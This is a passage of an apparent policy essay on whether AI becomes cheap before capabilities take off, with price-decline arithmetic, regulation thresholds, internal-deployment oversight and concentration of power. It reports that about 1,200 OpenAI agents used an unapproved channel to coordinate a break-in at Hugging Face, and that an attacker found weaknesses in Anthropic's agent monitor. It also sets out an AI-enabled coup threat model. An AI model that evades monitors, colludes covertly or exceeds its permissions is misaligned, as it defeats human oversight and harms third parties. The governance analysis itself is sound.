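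| Extend the research speedup per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simplified model of a software takeoff | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's own model that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is less independent than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from one company. METR's report was also the largest single influence on the overall forecast. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI gives about the same figure (2^0.8 = 1.74). If AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli estimated after allowing for extra chips, the factor is below 1.4.

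Their own model had not predicted a factor of 1.7. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. They offer several possible explanations for the error but no strong conclusion. The February date comes from the same model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 speedup. The date moves later when they also require the runs to match a smaller speedup in May.

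AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after his previous estimate. A forecast that can change this much so quickly is a weak basis for deciding whether a particular service will become cheap before capabilities take off.

Other forecasters also expect a takeoff soon, but are less confident that it will come in 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel reacted to the new evidence by moving its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who had blamed slow adoption on the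 models' shortcomings, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

In 2018, Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. He now expects very rapid progress very soon, and according to Mowshowitz, he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If output starts doubling yearly soon after such rapid progress, there won't have been time for a four-year doubling first.

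Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have drawn too much from METR's report. He points out that the report concerns the automation of AI research and contains no evidence about how easily an AI that excels at such research could learn everything else. People who expect slower progress often argue that AI will need data from other fields, and that collecting it will take time. If they are right, a takeoff in AI research could begin in 2027 while AI improved much more slowly at tasks such as month-end accounting.

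Most of the forecasts with later dates were made before METR's report. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 very unlikely to come true, but called such AI plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was. The experts' median probability was 20.5 percent and the superforecasters' was 18 percent, even assuming that AI already outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects.

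Recent forecasting errors are a reason to give those lower numbers less weight. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But these were forecasts of AI's abilities, so their errors are weak evidence on whether better abilities will set off a takeoff, which is what METR's respondents doubted.

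### Putting the dates together

With a takeoff date, however uncertain, it is possible to work out which of today's capabilities would become cheap in time. If the takeoff is *T* years away and firms need *D* years to adopt a service once it is affordable, the largest price gap that can close in time is

*F*^(*T* − *D*)

The price gap is today's price divided by the price at which most buyers would want the service. The table starts from December 2026 and covers only things AI can already do. For illustration, the last two columns assume that adoption takes two years.

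| Takeoff begins at the end of | Cheap in time, 13-fold fall | Cheap in time, 5-fold fall | In wide use, 13-fold fall | In wide use, 5-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | gap up to 13 | gap up to 5 | only if cheap by the end of 2025 | only if cheap by the end of 2025 |
| 2028 | gap up to 169 | gap up to 25 | only if cheap today | only if cheap today |
| 2030 | gap up to 28,600 | gap up to 625 | gap up to 169 | gap up to 25 |

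A task that AI can do today for $1,000, and that would sell widely at $1, will still be too expensive if a takeoff begins in 2027 or 2028. If the takeoff begins at the end of 2030, the task will be cheap enough only if prices fall at the faster rate, and it won't be in wide use at either rate. If the takeoff begins in 2035, even a 5-fold fall each year would cut prices by a factor of almost two million. Nearly everything AI can do now would be affordable years before the takeoff, giving firms time to adopt it.

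The newest capabilities have tended to start at higher prices. A tenfold higher starting price adds 0.9 years to the wait if prices fall at the faster rate, or 1.4 years at the slower one. Adoption delays add even more time. If prices fall 13-fold a year, an extra year of adoption adds as much to the wait as a starting price 13 times as high. Adoption may take less than two years for basic charts and much longer for medical tools.

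The calculation also assumes takeoff happens at a single moment. If the pace of progress rises gradually from twice to four times its earlier rate during 2027 and 2028, reasonable observers could disagree by a year about when takeoff began. For a service whose price gap is 50, that difference could change whether cheap deployment or takeoff comes first.

### The same research moves both dates

Much software research both lowers price and raises capability, although the example so far has treated these as separate trends. In Tadepalli's model, for instance, capability and efficiency both depend on the level of technology, *A*. The share of research tasks that still need people is *A*^(−*μ*), and the amount of research AI can do per unit of computation is *c* × *A*^*η*.

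If price and time horizon both depend on one level of technology in this way, the speed of research doesn't affect how far the best AI moves on during the wait. While the price of a task falls by a factor of *G*, the time horizon grows by a factor of

*G*^(ln 6.9 / ln 13) = *G*^0.75

In the formula, 6.9 is the factor by which the time horizon grows each year, and 13 is the factor by which the price falls each year. For a thousandfold fall in price, the formula gives the same growth factor of about 180, or 7.5 doublings of the time horizon. If research goes twice as fast, the wait shrinks from 2.7 to 1.35 years, but the time horizon still doubles 7.5 times in that period.

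In practice, a speedup would probably not affect everything equally. Better hardware lowers prices about 1.4-fold a year, and AI software research doesn't directly speed that up. If hardware progress stayed the same and the rest of the decline went twice as fast, prices would fall about 120-fold a year. The price of the $1,000 task would then take about 1.4 years to fall to $1, and the time horizon would double eight times in that period.

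AI would be less likely to become cheap first if capabilities sped up but prices didn't fall any faster. That could happen if AI companies used their extra research to build stronger models instead of making existing abilities cheaper. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the $1,000 task would take 2.7 years to become cheap, and the time horizon would double 15 times in that period. It would double five times while the price of another task fell tenfold. If prices fell 5-fold a year, the $1,000 task would take 4.3 years, and the time horizon would double 24 times.

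Faster research also does little to help people adopt AI sooner. A two-year adoption delay spans 5.6 doublings at the current pace and about 11 at twice that pace. So even if faster research made a service cheap much earlier, its users could end up further behind the best AI.

Both dates depend on the pace of research, so a forecaster shouldn't estimate them separately and then combine them as if they were independent. Suppose research is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, a service becomes cheap in two years and a takeoff begins in three. If it is slow, the service becomes cheap in four years and a takeoff begins in six. The service becomes cheap first in both cases. But a forecaster who treated the dates as independent would also count the combination of a slow price fall and an early takeoff, and would conclude that the takeoff has a 25 percent chance of coming first.

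Customers could face higher prices just as a takeoff begins, even while the software becomes more efficient. If AI systems that do research became extremely valuable to a developer, it might move chips from serving customers to running more of those systems. Customers would then compete for fewer chips.

### Would the economy change first?

How to divide chips between improving AI and using it is central to *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI. It has three parts:

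1. Investment in chips and in hardware and software research increases the supply of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Training uses some of that compute and inference uses the rest. Together, they determine what share of the economy's tasks AI can do and how much AI labour is available for each.
3. AI and human workers, together with equipment and other resources, produce the economy's output. People consume part of it and invest part of it, including in more AI.

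GATE assumes that one benevolent planner makes all these decisions to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Training a larger model can let AI do more tasks, while inference provides more digital workers for tasks it can already do. The best split of chips between training and inference is one where moving another chip either way would bring no benefit. If AI can do only a few tasks and already has plenty of workers for them, the next chip is probably worth more in training. If a new model can do thousands of jobs but there are only enough chips to run a few copies, the next chip is worth more in inference.

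In GATE, the acceleration comes from a feedback loop across the whole economy. AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for more AI, and that AI automates more work. Wide use therefore helps cause the acceleration, so the two are not independent events. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand the supply of chips and other equipment very quickly.

GATE assumes a single planner who uses AI wherever it most helps consumers, which is a poor way to predict what a company racing its competitors would do. Such a company might reserve its best system for building the next one. GATE also represents algorithmic progress with one number and leaves out the availability of data. It is better suited to exploring how growth and investment interact than to predicting whether AI will become cheap to deploy before its capabilities take off.

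In "Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D" (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, gave a broader argument that cheap deployment will come first. They argued that research and development accounts for a fairly small part of economic growth, and that much of the rest comes from giving workers more equipment and from improvements people make during ordinary work. They concluded that automating the whole range of jobs would be worth much more than automating research.

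They also argued that research is harder to automate than it looks. A scientist has to run experiments, handle equipment, deal with colleagues and notice when something has gone wrong. An AI that could do all of that could also do many other jobs, so AI would probably change much of the economy before it could replace researchers completely.

This is persuasive for a field like biology, where much of the work happens in a laboratory. It is weaker for AI research, most of which takes place on computers and produces results that software can often check. The companies that build AI also have a strong incentive to automate their own work first, and don't need to wait for customers or regulators. Anthropic's acceleration since 2025 is consistent with this objection, although the company still needs human researchers and more chips.

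Erdil and Barnett may still be right about where most of AI's value will come from. Even if automated AI research sets off a takeoff in 2028, ordinary work in offices, shops and factories could account for most of AI's value in 2040.

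## What does each order mean for oversight?

Oversight is the ability of developers, users and public authorities to see what AI systems do and correct them. If AI becomes cheap first, far too many systems will be in use for any authority to watch directly. If capabilities take off first, the most important systems will run in a few companies' data centres, where hardly anyone outside can see them.

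### Watching AI where people use it

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model. A second company trains it further on accounting records, a third builds the result into bookkeeping software, and a small firm uses that software to prepare its tax return. If the return is wrong, the small firm or the tax office will probably notice first. The second company could correct the model but may never hear of the mistake, and the original developer can't withdraw the model it published.

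The European Union's AI Act divides the duties among the companies in such chains. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes between companies that build models, those that fine-tune them, those that integrate them into products, and those that deploy them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report on the Act, gives the example of a shop that uses AI cameras to read its customers' emotions. The shop has to put up a notice, even though another company made the software.

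Supervising deployers requires officials in every country, and not all of them are in place. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU member states had told the European Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance, according to 高. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

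Wide use makes problems visible. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, warned that the draft AI Act did not address general-purpose models. The group's article in Tech Policy Press, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, argues that ChatGPT then made the gap "politically impossible to ignore". Small failures can help regulators learn which rules work, let courts decide who pays, and give insurers a record of claims for setting prices.

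How quickly courts learn depends on the law and on the kind of failure. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance trade, notes that only the attorney general can enforce New York's new AI safety law, so courts won't gain experience from private lawsuits under it.

Insurers have a different problem, which is that firms using the same model can all make the same error at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of a costly AI error. If the errors are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and usually between 80 and 120. If every firm uses the same model and the errors come from one fault in it, there may be no claims for decades and then 10,000 at once, so a long record without claims would be poor evidence that the model was safe.

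### Cheap checkers, expensive people

A firm can have a second AI model read everything the first one does and flag whatever looks wrong. The price of this check falls with other AI prices, but the price of a person's time doesn't. The average cost of overseeing one task is

*m* + *f* × *h*

where *m* is the cost of the automated check, *f* is the share of tasks that the checker passes to a person, and *h* is the cost of that person's review.

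Suppose a bookkeeping company runs 10,000 AI tasks a month. Each automated check costs 10 cents, the checker flags 1 percent of tasks, and a bookkeeper paid $20 an hour spends six minutes reviewing each flagged task. The company pays $1,000 a month for automated checks and $200 for human review. Then the price of AI falls 13-fold, and the company runs 13 times as many tasks. The automated checks still cost $1,000, but the bookkeepers now have 130 hours of reviewing to do instead of 10. To keep review time at 10 hours, the company would have to send them only one task in 1,300.

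The company would then be relying almost entirely on the checker. If the AI does something harmful in one task in 1,000 and the checker misses a tenth of those cases, one harmful task a month gets through at the start and 13 a month later. Cheap AI would let the company run several checkers on every task, but models with similar training may overlook the same things, which limits the benefit of adding more.

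A determined attacker can also get past a checker. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. He found several previously unknown weaknesses.

### Systems that stay inside the company

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a company that automates their work can pull further ahead of its competitors. It may then prefer to keep the system from them.

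In the takeoff-first order, these systems most need oversight, and they would be in only a few places. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, with live access to monitoring data. A similar arrangement for AI wouldn't need a large workforce. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July 2026. That would be enough to assign six inspectors to each of six companies, but far too few to oversee millions of businesses.

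Inspectors still need to know what to inspect, and public use helps them find out. When a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it, whether or not the developer cooperates. Kwon and Casper note that internal use provides none of this information. Internal systems also tend to have fewer safeguards and more permissions. Some comply with any request, and some can edit experimental code or launch training runs.

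These systems also change without a release to prompt a new assessment. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January and adjusts it daily in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a report under the company's criteria. A takeoff would make this worse. If capabilities improved four times as fast, a quarterly report would cover as much progress as an annual one used to. Outside inspectors would also have to check the newest systems with older AI, unless the company let them use its newer AI.

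Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a system before using it internally, particularly for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They also recommend that companies limit which staff can use the system, and have one body oversee decisions about its use and another handle daily supervision. Finally, they recommend that companies share safety information with government agencies and agree on emergency plans with them.

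Charnock and colleagues propose more specific disclosures. For example, a developer would report how long its internal models work without human direction and what share of changes to its training process human experts review. The second figure would show whether human review was keeping up with the AI's output.

Publishing such figures could reveal a company's research strategy or push its competitors to automate faster. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that companies publish brief summaries and give the details confidentially to regulators or auditors. A few outsiders could then check the company's claims, but everyone else would have to trust those outsiders, as readers of METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic already do.

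### Twelve hundred agents

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that having only one site to supervise doesn't make supervision easy. The company was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills in separate environments. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation that followed, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unapproved channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents used the channel to coordinate a several-day break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

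OpenAI defined the incident as lasting seven days. If all 1,200 agents had worked nonstop throughout, they would have produced about 200,000 hours of activity. A person who could check each hour of it in six minutes would have needed ten years of full-time work. The real total was probably lower, but people could still have read only a small part of it as it happened.

Investigating an incident afterwards is slow too. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry, including into whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. During a takeoff, the developer might replace the models before the inquiry ended.

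Public authorities had even less information. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Andrš (2026) adds in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI, a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role.

This is one case from a test of hacking skills, so we can't infer from it how often agents would behave this way in ordinary work. If AI becomes cheap first, thousands of firms will be able to afford 1,200 agents, but few will have security staff as good as OpenAI's, so the case isn't an argument for spreading agents among more companies.

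### What the law covers in late 2026

Most rules for advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The threshold is 10^25 in the EU (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*) and 10^26 in New York (IRMI). California and Illinois use nearly identical definitions (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). The table's third column relies mainly on Kwon and Casper's analysis.

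| Law | Models covered | What authorities learn about internal use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Above 10^25 operations, plus smaller models the Commission designates | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
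| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a register of developers | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Nearly the same as in the other two states | Adds mandatory independent audits | Starts in 2027 |

The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

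Lawyers disagree about whether those powers extend to a model that its developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide from the law firm Weil, says the Act generally doesn't apply unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. Andrš warns companies not to count on being exempt. Kwon and Casper find that even if the Act applies, developers owe regulators the most detailed reports only when they put a model on the market.

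The American state laws mention internal use explicitly, but California and New York require an assessment only before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, and neither law defines the word. The reports under these laws are summaries that officials cannot independently verify. Federal rules are even weaker. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a June 2026 order that lets companies volunteer to show the government their models before release. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

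### Thresholds that wear away

A threshold based on training computation is easy to apply. The developer can estimate the number before training starts, and most small companies never come near it. But it loses its connection with capability as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 operations to produce today. If algorithmic efficiency rises 3-fold a year, then in three years it will take

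10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of how fast the computation needed to train a model with a given capability falls, ranging from three-fold to 60-fold a year. At the three-fold rate, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold 27-fold after three years to keep covering the same capability. At the 60-fold rate, the capability would take less than 5 × 10^19 operations by then. The paper warns that this kind of regulation would probably become unworkable if an ordinary consumer's graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

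Fine-tuning is another way around the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used for the original training, so a company can change a model's behaviour considerably with very little additional computation.

The largest training runs are growing, so a fixed training-compute threshold will still cover the companies at the frontier, but it will stop covering developers who can reproduce older capabilities with less compute. Training thresholds therefore suit the takeoff-first order better, because the most important developers would be few and would have very large computing budgets. In the cheap-first order, models below the threshold would have much of the capability that worried lawmakers when they set it.

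Experts also disagree about where to set the compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include thresholds. The level above which they would ban training altogether ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, they will take more than six years to make up that thousandfold difference.

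Ord adds that capability now also depends on how much computation a model spends on each task when people use it. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that a tenfold increase in inference is worth as much as multiplying training computation by 10^0.7, or about 5. In powers of ten, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times its usual inference would perform at a level of about

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

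This is close to a model trained with 10^27 operations, though the actual training run falls below every threshold in the table. Ord acknowledges that many methods stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase, but developers have been raising that limit quickly. People might at first do this only for a few valuable tasks because of the cost.

The same model could then be harmless with one customer's budget and dangerous with another's. A threshold can separate dangerous models from safe ones but, as Ord points out, not dangerous uses from safe ones. He considers a lower threshold for models that have learned to use extra inference well, though it would be harder to apply. The EU's code of practice takes a step in this direction by listing more inference as a reason to update a model's safety report, but the developer decides whether the change is important enough.

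*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that researchers are coming to see training thresholds as a useful first filter that can't work alone. In the EU, the Commission can already change the threshold, or designate a model based on its test results or its reach in the European market, according to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Reach is a sensible criterion if AI becomes cheap first, but it would miss a model that only its developer uses.

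New York has added a revenue test. Its law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Better algorithms don't make this threshold outdated. But a company that lived on investors' money and kept its best system for its own research might sell too little to be covered, and this kind of company would need oversight if takeoff came first.

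### Many users or a few developers?

People who favour wide use argue that it makes AI safer because many users find many faults while the stakes are still low. This works well for errors that are frequent, visible and similar across models, such as wrong tax returns. It works less well for the newest systems, because cheap AI is usually older. Years of experience with bookkeeping assistants would not reveal how an automated researcher behaves when it can launch its own training runs. Wide use also gives AI to people who want to do harm. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so some of these people will be able to remove a recent model's safeguards, and they won't report the results.

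Having only a few developers means fewer sites to supervise, but that makes oversight easier only if inspectors can get in, look at systems while they are running and require changes. No law in the table clearly gives them all of these powers for internal models. Missing a fault would also do more harm, because a fault in an AI that helps train its successors could end up in every product the developer later sells, while a fault in one firm's bookkeeping assistant affects that firm's customers.

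Wide use with good reporting is probably the better way to learn about most everyday harms. It can't replace on-site inspection of developers, because their internal systems will be ahead of what the public can buy whether AI becomes cheap first or its capabilities take off first. The local offices that supervise shops, hospitals and accountants matter most if AI becomes cheap first.

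## What does each order mean for the concentration of power?

Cheaper AI lets more people and companies afford a given capability, which should spread power more widely. But the richest developers benefit from the same savings and can use them to build more capable AI, and a few companies control most of the chips. So price alone doesn't determine whether AI spreads power or concentrates it.

### Two effects of greater efficiency

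Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how falling training costs affect large and small developers. They adapted their model from a 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues about training AI with less data. In the model, a developer buys computation and uses it to train an AI system. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms both improve the performance a developer can get for the same money.

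As training gets cheaper, more developers can afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training a system to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. Each developer can also get higher performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect, so the largest investors still reach new capabilities first.

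Suppose a large company spends $1 billion on training, a small one spends $10 million, and a useful capability costs $50 million to produce. Only the large company can afford it. If efficiency then rises tenfold, the capability costs $5 million and the small company can afford it too. But the large company can now buy what used to cost $10 billion, and the small one what used to cost $100 million, so the ratio between them is still 100 to 1.

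If efficiency rises *G*-fold a year and neither budget changes, the small company needs this many years to match what the large one can do today:

ln(100) / ln(*G*)

With a 3-fold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.4-fold gain from hardware, *G* is 4.2 and the wait is 3.2 years. The wait never gets shorter, because the large company keeps improving too, and it gets longer if the large company's budget grows faster than the small company's. If the large company's budget grew 4-fold a year, like Anthropic's spending on computing, and the small company's stayed the same, the wait would grow by almost a year every year.

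People can use AI that they didn't train themselves, although the simple model assumes they can't. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model benefits from its developer's spending, and customers can pay to use a closed model, but only on its developer's terms. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, partly because open-weight developers also have large budgets. Small organisations therefore depend heavily on what a few large investors decide to release.

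### When a lead matters

A patient who needs advice about a rash benefits from AI that can identify it, even if a hospital elsewhere has something better. On tasks like this, improvement beyond a certain point is often worth little. For example, computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best system is hardly more useful than a cheap one. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up on such tasks, although leaders may keep their customers by building AI into products people already use.

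In a lawsuit, by contrast, each side needs better arguments than the other. Economists often describe contests with a formula like this one, which gives the weaker side's chance of winning:

*x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

Here *x* and *y* are the resources of the weaker and stronger sides, and *m* measures how much an advantage in resources affects the outcome. If the stronger side has 100 times the resources and *m* is 0.5, the weaker side wins about 9 percent of the time. If cheaper AI makes both sides ten times as effective, that percentage stays the same, but either side would win less often if it refused to use AI while the other side used it.

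Many activities fall in between. In cybersecurity, an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the defender's model missed. But if a cheap model can find every serious flaw in a small program, a better model doesn't help the attacker. Large developers could also use their best models to protect everyone else. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may fail in biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

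In markets and research, too, some benefits of AI depend on being ahead of rivals and others don't. A shop that uses AI to plan its deliveries saves money whatever its competitors use, while a trading firm may profit only if it reacts faster than its rivals. Patients benefit from a new drug whoever discovers it, but only one company may get the patent. In AI research, a lead is especially valuable because a developer can use its better AI to extend the lead.

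A takeoff would also turn the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. At the recent pace, the best open-weight model's lag of 93 days is about 0.7 doublings of the time horizon. If capabilities improved four times as fast, the same lag would be 2.8 doublings, and a model that could complete one-day tasks would be competing with one that could complete week-long tasks.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

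"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group that controls very capable AI could seize a country. Today, anyone attempting this needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse, but AI could replace those people.

Davidson explains the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46* (2025), starting with how coups work without AI. In a military coup, part of the armed forces takes over the government. Soldiers generally want to avoid fighting one another, so they tend to support whichever side they expect to win. The plotters might capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and rely on everyone seeing that nobody objects. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers can't safely ask one another what they think.

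In an executive coup, an elected leader gradually removes the limits on their own power, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it became authoritarian. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but he thinks they are more vulnerable to executive coups.

AI could make executive coups easier by giving a leader better strategic advice than the courts and opposition parties have. This advantage would be large if the leader could also keep them from getting similar AI. The leader would also need fewer willing officials, because an AI system might simply follow instructions to help with mass surveillance, whereas many people would refuse or would at least want a justification they could believe.

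The most extreme case is an army of robots. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so a president would struggle to get their help with a coup. Davidson points out that current law might allow the military to program robots to follow the president's orders alone. He also thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of the robots secretly obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

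Exclusive access to the strongest AI is more likely if capabilities take off first, because those systems would then be inside a few companies that tell outsiders little about them. If AI becomes cheap first, courts, journalists and opposition parties will have capable AI of their own. But a government could still create a loyal robot army by buying a million cheap robots and programming them all to obey one person.

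### Rivals, governments and physical limits

One reply is that no developer is far enough ahead to take over. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
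| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had less than three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, and Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. A group that tried to seize power with one company's AI would probably face opponents with access to another's. But chip counts don't include secret improvements in software, which could let one developer pull ahead during a takeoff. All five developers also belong to American companies, so an American president might be able to pressure them all at once. Competition is therefore better protection against a company's leaders than against a head of state.

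Governments can also restrain companies, since they have police and armies and can shut down a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, so the cloud companies that own the chips could cut them off. A government or cloud company would have to discover the plot in time, which is hard if the developer keeps its best models secret.

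Shareholders might also restrain a company's leaders, but not always. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that Anthropic's seven co-founders will keep 50.1 percent of shareholder votes after the company goes public. A separate trust will appoint most of the board. Outside investors won't be able to outvote the founders, so the trust will be the more important check.

Government control is no protection if the head of government is leading the coup. Giving the courts, the legislature and the opposition their own access to advanced AI would help more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within each country. These measures would be much easier to adopt before a takeoff than during one.

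Physical limits could slow a group that had only software. In Ghana, military rulers once handed power back after much of society turned against them. AI might soon replace some of the office workers whose cooperation such rulers need, but it can't replace farmers, miners or lorry drivers until factories have built many robots. New weapons may also need slow and expensive tests. But these limits matter most for governing a country over months and years, and less for a coup, which can succeed within days if enough soldiers believe it has already succeeded.

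### Who owns the chips and earns the money?

If AI becomes cheap first, millions of people may rely on it while a few companies own the machines it runs on. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their share grew while the price of a given level of AI performance was falling about 13-fold a year.

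Google owned about a quarter of the total, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to making up the difference.

These companies control less of AI than their chip ownership suggests, because they rent many of their chips to others. Use is less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about 15 to 20 percent.

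Their share could grow quickly. If the two companies started with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40 percent after about two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Epoch AI offers this as a simple illustration, not a forecast. As their share neared 100 percent, the companies could keep growing that fast only if chip production sped up.

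Revenue is already more concentrated than computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026 and cites an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June. Revenue was growing fast, so the two companies' June figure was probably closer to $90 billion, or about half of the industry's total. That share is approximate because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives.

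By November, Anthropic's revenue alone had reached a rate of $81 billion a year (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). The company also warned in its filing that growth might slow sharply.

A large market share doesn't necessarily give a company power over its customers. A bookkeeper who can choose among ten similar models can switch if one supplier raises its price. Revenue also understates the use of open-weight models, which people can run without paying the developer. But revenue helps determine who can pay for the next generation of chips and models. If lower prices increase demand enough, the largest suppliers will become richer.

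The suppliers also depend on one another. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing power to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. Google and Microsoft also develop competing models. This makes it harder for any one company to dominate, but a small group of them still holds a great deal of power.

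### Losing influence without a coup

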